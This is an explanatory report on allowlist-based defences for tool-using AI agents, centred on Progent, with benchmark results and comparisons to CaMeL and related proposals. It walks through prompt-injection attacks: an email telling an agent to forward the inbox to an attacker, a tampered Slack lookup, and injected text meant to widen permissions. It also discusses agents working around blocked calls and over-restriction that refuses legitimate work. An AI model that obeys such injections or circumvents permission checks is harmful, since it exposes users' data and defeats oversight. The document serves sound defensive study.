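The email contains a request to summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The first list permits none of this. The model therefore proposes a second list with three more tools, which read emails, look up Slack accounts and send Slack messages. Someone has to approve this list because it permits more than the first, much as US commanders generally need a higher command's approval for measures that permit more force. The agent then looks up the user's Slack name, which is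 "alice", and the model proposes a third list that allows Slack messages only to that name. This change only removes permissions, so it takes effect without approval.

Next, the agent reads the 20 most recent emails, one of which contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. The model that writes the lists may detect the attack and leave the list unchanged. If it follows the instruction instead, it will propose adding permission to send email, which the approver can refuse. The agent may also follow the instruction and try to forward the inbox, but no rule covers that call, so the checker blocks it and returns an error message. The agent then posts the summary to Slack and finishes the task.

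When Progent blocks a call, its default error message tells the agent to "try other tools or arguments" and complete the user's task. Claude Code and Codex instead instruct agents not to work around a refusal. Progent's message can be useful if the allowlist is tight, because every alternative has to pass the same check. In a test with an agent for medical records, the checker blocked a call to delete the database, and the agent then wrote code that did the job correctly. But if the allowlist has a gap, the message encourages the agent to find it.

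### How the solver tests a change

It can be hard to tell by reading whether a change adds permissions, because rules may contain text patterns and several combined conditions. Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values could satisfy a set of logical conditions. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that list P permits. A new list P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the old list already permits every call the new one permits. For each tool, the solver checks whether there could be a call that the new list permits and the old one does not. If there could be, the change needs approval.

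In the example, the second list allows Slack messages to anyone and the third allows them only to alice, so the third cannot permit a message that the second forbids. The solver can prove this without trying every message. Adding permission to send email fails the test because the old list permitted no email. A change that removes one permission and adds another also needs approval, even if the list doesn't get longer.

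Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can therefore only shrink or stay the same, which Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. This holds even if an attacker completely controls the model that proposes the changes, because the solver compares the rules and does not rely on the model's reasons for them.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers changes to the list and does not ensure that the first list is good. Shi and colleagues assume that users make honest requests, but an honest request can still be vague. In their banking tests, some requests gave the model little basis for restrictions, and its first lists were too broad. When those lists stayed fixed, 9.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 2.8% when updates narrowed them.

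An attacker can also do harm through calls that the list permits. Suppose an attacker had tampered with the Slack lookup in the example so that it returned the attacker's name. The third list would then have allowed messages only to the attacker. The solver would correctly have classified this change as a narrowing, so no one would have had to approve it, and the agent could have sent the summary of the user's emails to the attacker. Shi and colleagues exclude some harm of this kind from what Progent is meant to prevent, such as when text persuades an agent to pick the attacker's product from several valid options.

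Automatic narrowing also creates a risk of over-restriction. An email could lead the model to remove permission to post on Slack, and the change would take effect immediately. The agent then couldn't finish its task until someone approved restoring the permission. The guarantee protects only against excessive permissions, and only if the approver refuses dangerous requests.

### AgentDojo and ASB

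Shi and colleagues used two benchmarks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench (ASB). AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in banking, Slack, travel booking and office work. Its attacks are prompt injections in material that the agent's tools return, such as emails or web pages. It measures how many of the user's tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed. ASB covers ten kinds of agent, with attacks phrased in five ways. Its attackers also add malicious tools and try to get the agent to use them.

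Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% with no defence to 1.0% on AgentDojo, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, ran the agent and wrote the lists. The researchers also examined ASB attacks that had succeeded in an earlier version of the experiment. Most involved malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate ones, and the researchers thought that people would also struggle to tell them apart without knowing which tools to trust.

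In both tests, the approver accepted every request to widen the list. Shi and colleagues chose this setting to represent a careless user. This choice makes the results more impressive, but it also means the approval step stopped none of the attacks. The protection came from GPT-4o, which wrote narrow lists and rarely proposed the permissions that attackers wanted.

Weaker models did this much less well. In an experiment from the earlier version of the paper, Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download, wrote the lists for the Slack tasks. When its first list never changed, no attacks succeeded and the agent completed 13 of 21 tasks. When the checker accepted all its changes, the agent completed 17 tasks, but 35% of attacks succeeded. Some attacks also targeted the updates directly, by adding a sentence that told the model writing the lists to permit the necessary tools. With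 GPT-4o writing them, this raised the success rate of attacks on the banking agent from 2.8% to 12.5%. Refusing dangerous changes would matter most in cases like these.

Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo needed approval. The number was probably this low partly because the researchers had permitted common read-only tools for every task, so the model rarely had to request them. The share of tasks that would interrupt a person could be higher than 6%, because one task can involve several updates. If each task had three updates, each with an independent 6% chance of needing approval, about 17% of tasks would interrupt someone. Even when requests are rare, they help only if the person reads them, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

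### How approval affects task completion

In tests with GPT-4o, the earlier version of the paper also compares two ways of handling changes to the list. One keeps the first list fixed for the whole task, while the other applies every change as if someone had approved it. The table also includes an agent with no defence and one with a fixed menu of tools. Completion rates are for tasks without an attack.

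| | All tasks completed | All attacks successful | Slack tasks completed | Slack attacks successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 79.4% | 41.2% | 95.2% | 80.0% |
| Progent, first list fixed | 70.1% | 3.8% | 61.9% | 0.0% |
| Progent, every change accepted | 76.3% | 2.2% | 90.5% | 1.0% |
| Fixed menu of tools | 66.0% | 8.4% | 71.4% | 6.7% |

Accepting changes raised the number of completed tasks from 68 to 74 of 97 overall, and from 13 to 19 of 21 on Slack. Some Slack tasks, like the one in Alice's email, needed tools that nobody could have inferred from the user's request. With updates, Progent completed three fewer tasks than the agent with no defence, a difference too small to be sure that Progent caused it.

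Progent can also refuse every widening of the allowlist automatically, or ask a person to decide. With automatic refusal, the agent would probably complete no more tasks than with a fixed initial list, because the list could only get narrower. If a careful person approved every legitimate request, the agent should complete about as many tasks as when every widening is accepted automatically, provided the person is available and can recognise which requests are legitimate.

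Security and task completion do not always conflict. Under attack, the agent completed 61.2% of its tasks using Progent with updates, compared with 53.4% with no defence. Blocking the attacker's calls apparently let the agent return to the user's request. But Progent increased the average time per task from 4.5 seconds to 13.25, almost entirely because of the extra model calls needed to write and update the lists. Checking the agent's calls took only 0.002 seconds per task.

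### A fixed menu and CaMeL

With the fixed menu in the table, a model chose the tools for each task before the agent started, and the agent could use no others. The menu couldn't restrict the values passed to a tool, so it had to permit email to everyone or to no one. This is why it did worse than Progent on both measures overall. It completed 13 fewer tasks than the agent with no defence and still let 8.4% of attacks succeed.

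A different fixed allowlist did much better on ASB. Developers listed the trusted tools by hand and used the same list for every task. It stopped all the attacks, and agents completed about 69% of tasks while under attack, compared with 71% with no defence. Task completion fell so little because no ASB task required a tool outside the list. A company whose agent does the same predictable work every day could expect similar results, but the test does not show how well the list would work for a new kind of request.

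CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, fixes the agent's plan in advance, as well as its tools. A model writes the plan as a short program, using only the user's request, before the agent reads anything untrusted. An interpreter then runs the program and prevents text in emails or web pages from changing its steps. For example, Ruth might ask her agent to search her email for the date of the next meeting and send it to Daniel. An attacker's email could make the agent send the wrong date, but it could not add another recipient.

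Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. This seven-point drop is larger than Progent's three-point drop, although the two experiments started from different completion rates. However, CaMeL's protection does not depend on a model noticing an attack or on anyone refusing a request. Shi and colleagues point out that CaMeL requires substantial changes to the agent, whereas Progent can be added between an existing agent and its tools.

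An agent that plans first can't follow the instructions in Alice's email, even though the user wants it to, because it must complete the plan before reading them. Preventing untrusted text from adding steps to the plan blocks legitimate instructions like Alice's as well as an attacker's. Progent can do the task, but only by asking someone to approve the new permissions.

### Reducing the need for approval

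*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, tries to make agents plan around their permissions instead of discovering them through refusals. It proposes measuring the share of an agent's consequential actions that it can take safely without a person's approval. This measure is a useful addition because two defences can stop the same attacks but interrupt people at very different rates. The paper's agent considers the security policy when it plans, so it can choose steps that will not need approval. On the AgentDojo and WASP benchmarks, it acted without approval more often and completed as many tasks.

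Training can also make an agent request less authority. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) defined how much authority would be sufficient for each task, then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to stay within that limit. In a study of 400 tasks, the training reduced the rate at which the model used excess authority by 6.99 percentage points without reducing its existing abilities. Their agents worked in environments that ran their commands, whereas Yang and colleagues had trained and tested models with simulated tools. Tu and Tu recommend using the training in addition to permission checks and sandboxes.

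A simpler approach is to put a list of permitted tools in the agent's instructions for each request. *OverAct* (2026) includes this among several prompts for agents that tend to do more than the user asked. Another prompt tells the agent to ask one clarifying question if a request is ambiguous. These prompts are easy to write, but they only instruct the agent, so they offer no protection if it ignores them.

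### Harm from permissions that are safe on their own

Checking each call separately against an allowlist can miss harm that comes from a combination of calls. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) gives the example of a company that allows an employee to draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not to do both for the same payment. An agent with both permissions could pay a fraudulent invoice through two calls that the list allows. To prevent this, the rules have to cover the sequence of actions and who takes each one.

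Parkinson and colleagues propose that no agent should have all three of these permissions in the same session: to handle untrusted material, to hold sensitive data, and to send data out or change things. A permission still counts after the agent gives it up, because the agent remembers what it read. The session ends only when the system discards the agent's working memory.

Their design also makes permissions more expensive as an agent approaches the ceiling. The agent pays for extra permissions from a limited budget, and the price includes a multiplier of

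1 / (1 − φ),

where φ is the share of the forbidden combination that the agent has already reached. The multiplier is 1.5 with one of the three properties and 3 with two. The system refuses the third outright. Because the agent can see the prices when it plans, it could choose a cheaper route or give up a permission it no longer needs. This is a proposal that nobody has yet tested, and Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that an agent has no natural reason to save its budget.

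The ceiling could also block useful work. To carry out the instructions in Alice's email, the agent has to read untrusted messages in a private inbox and then post a summary to Slack. This task has all three properties, so the ceiling would forbid it unless the designers made an exception for messages to the user's own account. Progent permits the task but has no general rule against the dangerous combination.

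Permissions can also combine across agents. Suppose Ruth's agent may write to Daniel, and Daniel's agent may read his mail and publish on the company's website. Neither allowlist lets Ruth's agent publish, but together they allow information from her mailbox to reach the public. An agent with no access to a file can also be dangerous if it can approve another agent's access.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, gives a method for looking for such routes before the agents are deployed. It links two agents if they can communicate, either directly or through something one writes to and the other reads, and if their permissions reach resources far enough apart in the organisation. The distance between two resources depends on the smallest unit that contains both. It is 0.5 if only the whole company contains both and 0.125 if they share a department, and it falls by a factor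 of four with each further level. A multiplier between 1 and 2 then accounts for sensitive data.

With a threshold of 0.3, for example, the method would leave out every pair of agents working within one department, because their score could not exceed 0.25. It would link agents whose permissions span two departments if they had a way to influence each other. Security staff could examine these links for dangerous combinations. A link does not show that data will flow along it. The method also assumes that two agents that can communicate can influence each other in both directions, so it may flag many harmless pairs. The right threshold depends on how many flagged pairs the staff have time to check.

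There is no standard way yet to limit accumulated permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 89 sources, lists this as one of the two main unsolved problems in authorising agents, along with enforcing permissions while an agent is working.

### Act, ask or abstain

Refusing every unlisted action is simple, but some unlisted actions are much closer to what the owner wanted than others. Armesto and Kolb propose a delegation envelope, a set of actions that an organisation has authorised in advance. The agent acts on its own inside the envelope, asks a person at the boundary, and either refers the decision to someone with authority or abstains outside it.

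An action is inside the envelope only if it fits what the user asked for, relies on acceptable information, follows a permitted procedure and falls within the agent's authority. In Armesto and Kolb's example, an agent has to rebook an employee's trip because a meeting has moved. It may place a temporary hold on a new ticket if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the extra cost is no more than 200. It must use the current travel policy and flight data less than 15 minutes old. If the extra cost is close to the limit, the agent asks. It may not buy a ticket or change an international trip without approval.

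The agent often cannot be certain that all four conditions are met, so Armesto and Kolb require more certainty for more serious actions. An organisation might require 80% certainty for a hold, which the agent can release, and 99% for a purchase. An agent that was 95% certain could then hold the ticket but not buy it. Like Arkin's threshold for robots, this works only if the agent's estimates are accurate.

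The envelope's formal definition has only an inside and an outside, so the designer has to decide how close to the limit an action must be before the agent asks. Widening this boundary causes more interruptions but leaves fewer decisions to the agent. Armesto and Kolb ran no experiments, so it is unknown whether agents would sort actions reliably into the three groups.

### Legitimate requests that look like attacks

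Progent's tests measure completed tasks and successful attacks, but not how often the checker wrongly refuses a call. Completion rates are only an indirect measure of wrong refusals, because an agent can sometimes recover from one by finding another route, and it can fail a task for reasons unrelated to permissions. The clearest sign of over-restriction is the drop from 20 completed Slack tasks with no defence to 13 when the first allowlist was kept fixed. Tests of other systems, such as the comparison of coding agents' permission checkers with and without a stated limit, measure wrong refusals directly.

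The Slack results are also the best evidence on unforeseen needs, since the agent learned only during the task which tools it required. However, those needs were all part of the user's request, and responding to an emergency often is not. Suppose Ruth asks her agent to summarise her mail, and the agent finds a warning from the IT department that anyone who sent Daniel a file should contact the security desk. Progent instructs the model that updates the list to permit only what the user's task requires. A summary does not require contacting the desk, so the model would probably not even propose allowing it.

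The warning also looks much like a prompt injection, because it is an emailed instruction for the agent to write to someone new. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful when an agent carries out instructions that someone planted in an email. A system could therefore score perfectly on attacks by never acting on anything unexpected in Ruth's mail, including the real warning. If the model did propose the permission, Progent could ask Ruth to decide, but she might be on a flight.

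Armesto and Kolb suggest a fairer test, in which researchers change one condition of a task, such as who has authority, while keeping the request plausible. They would count how often an agent acts without authority and how often it asks about something it was already allowed to do. An agent that referred every decision to a person would do perfectly on the first measure and very badly on the second. To cover cases like Ruth's, the test would need both real and fake warnings, and some cases where nobody is available to answer.
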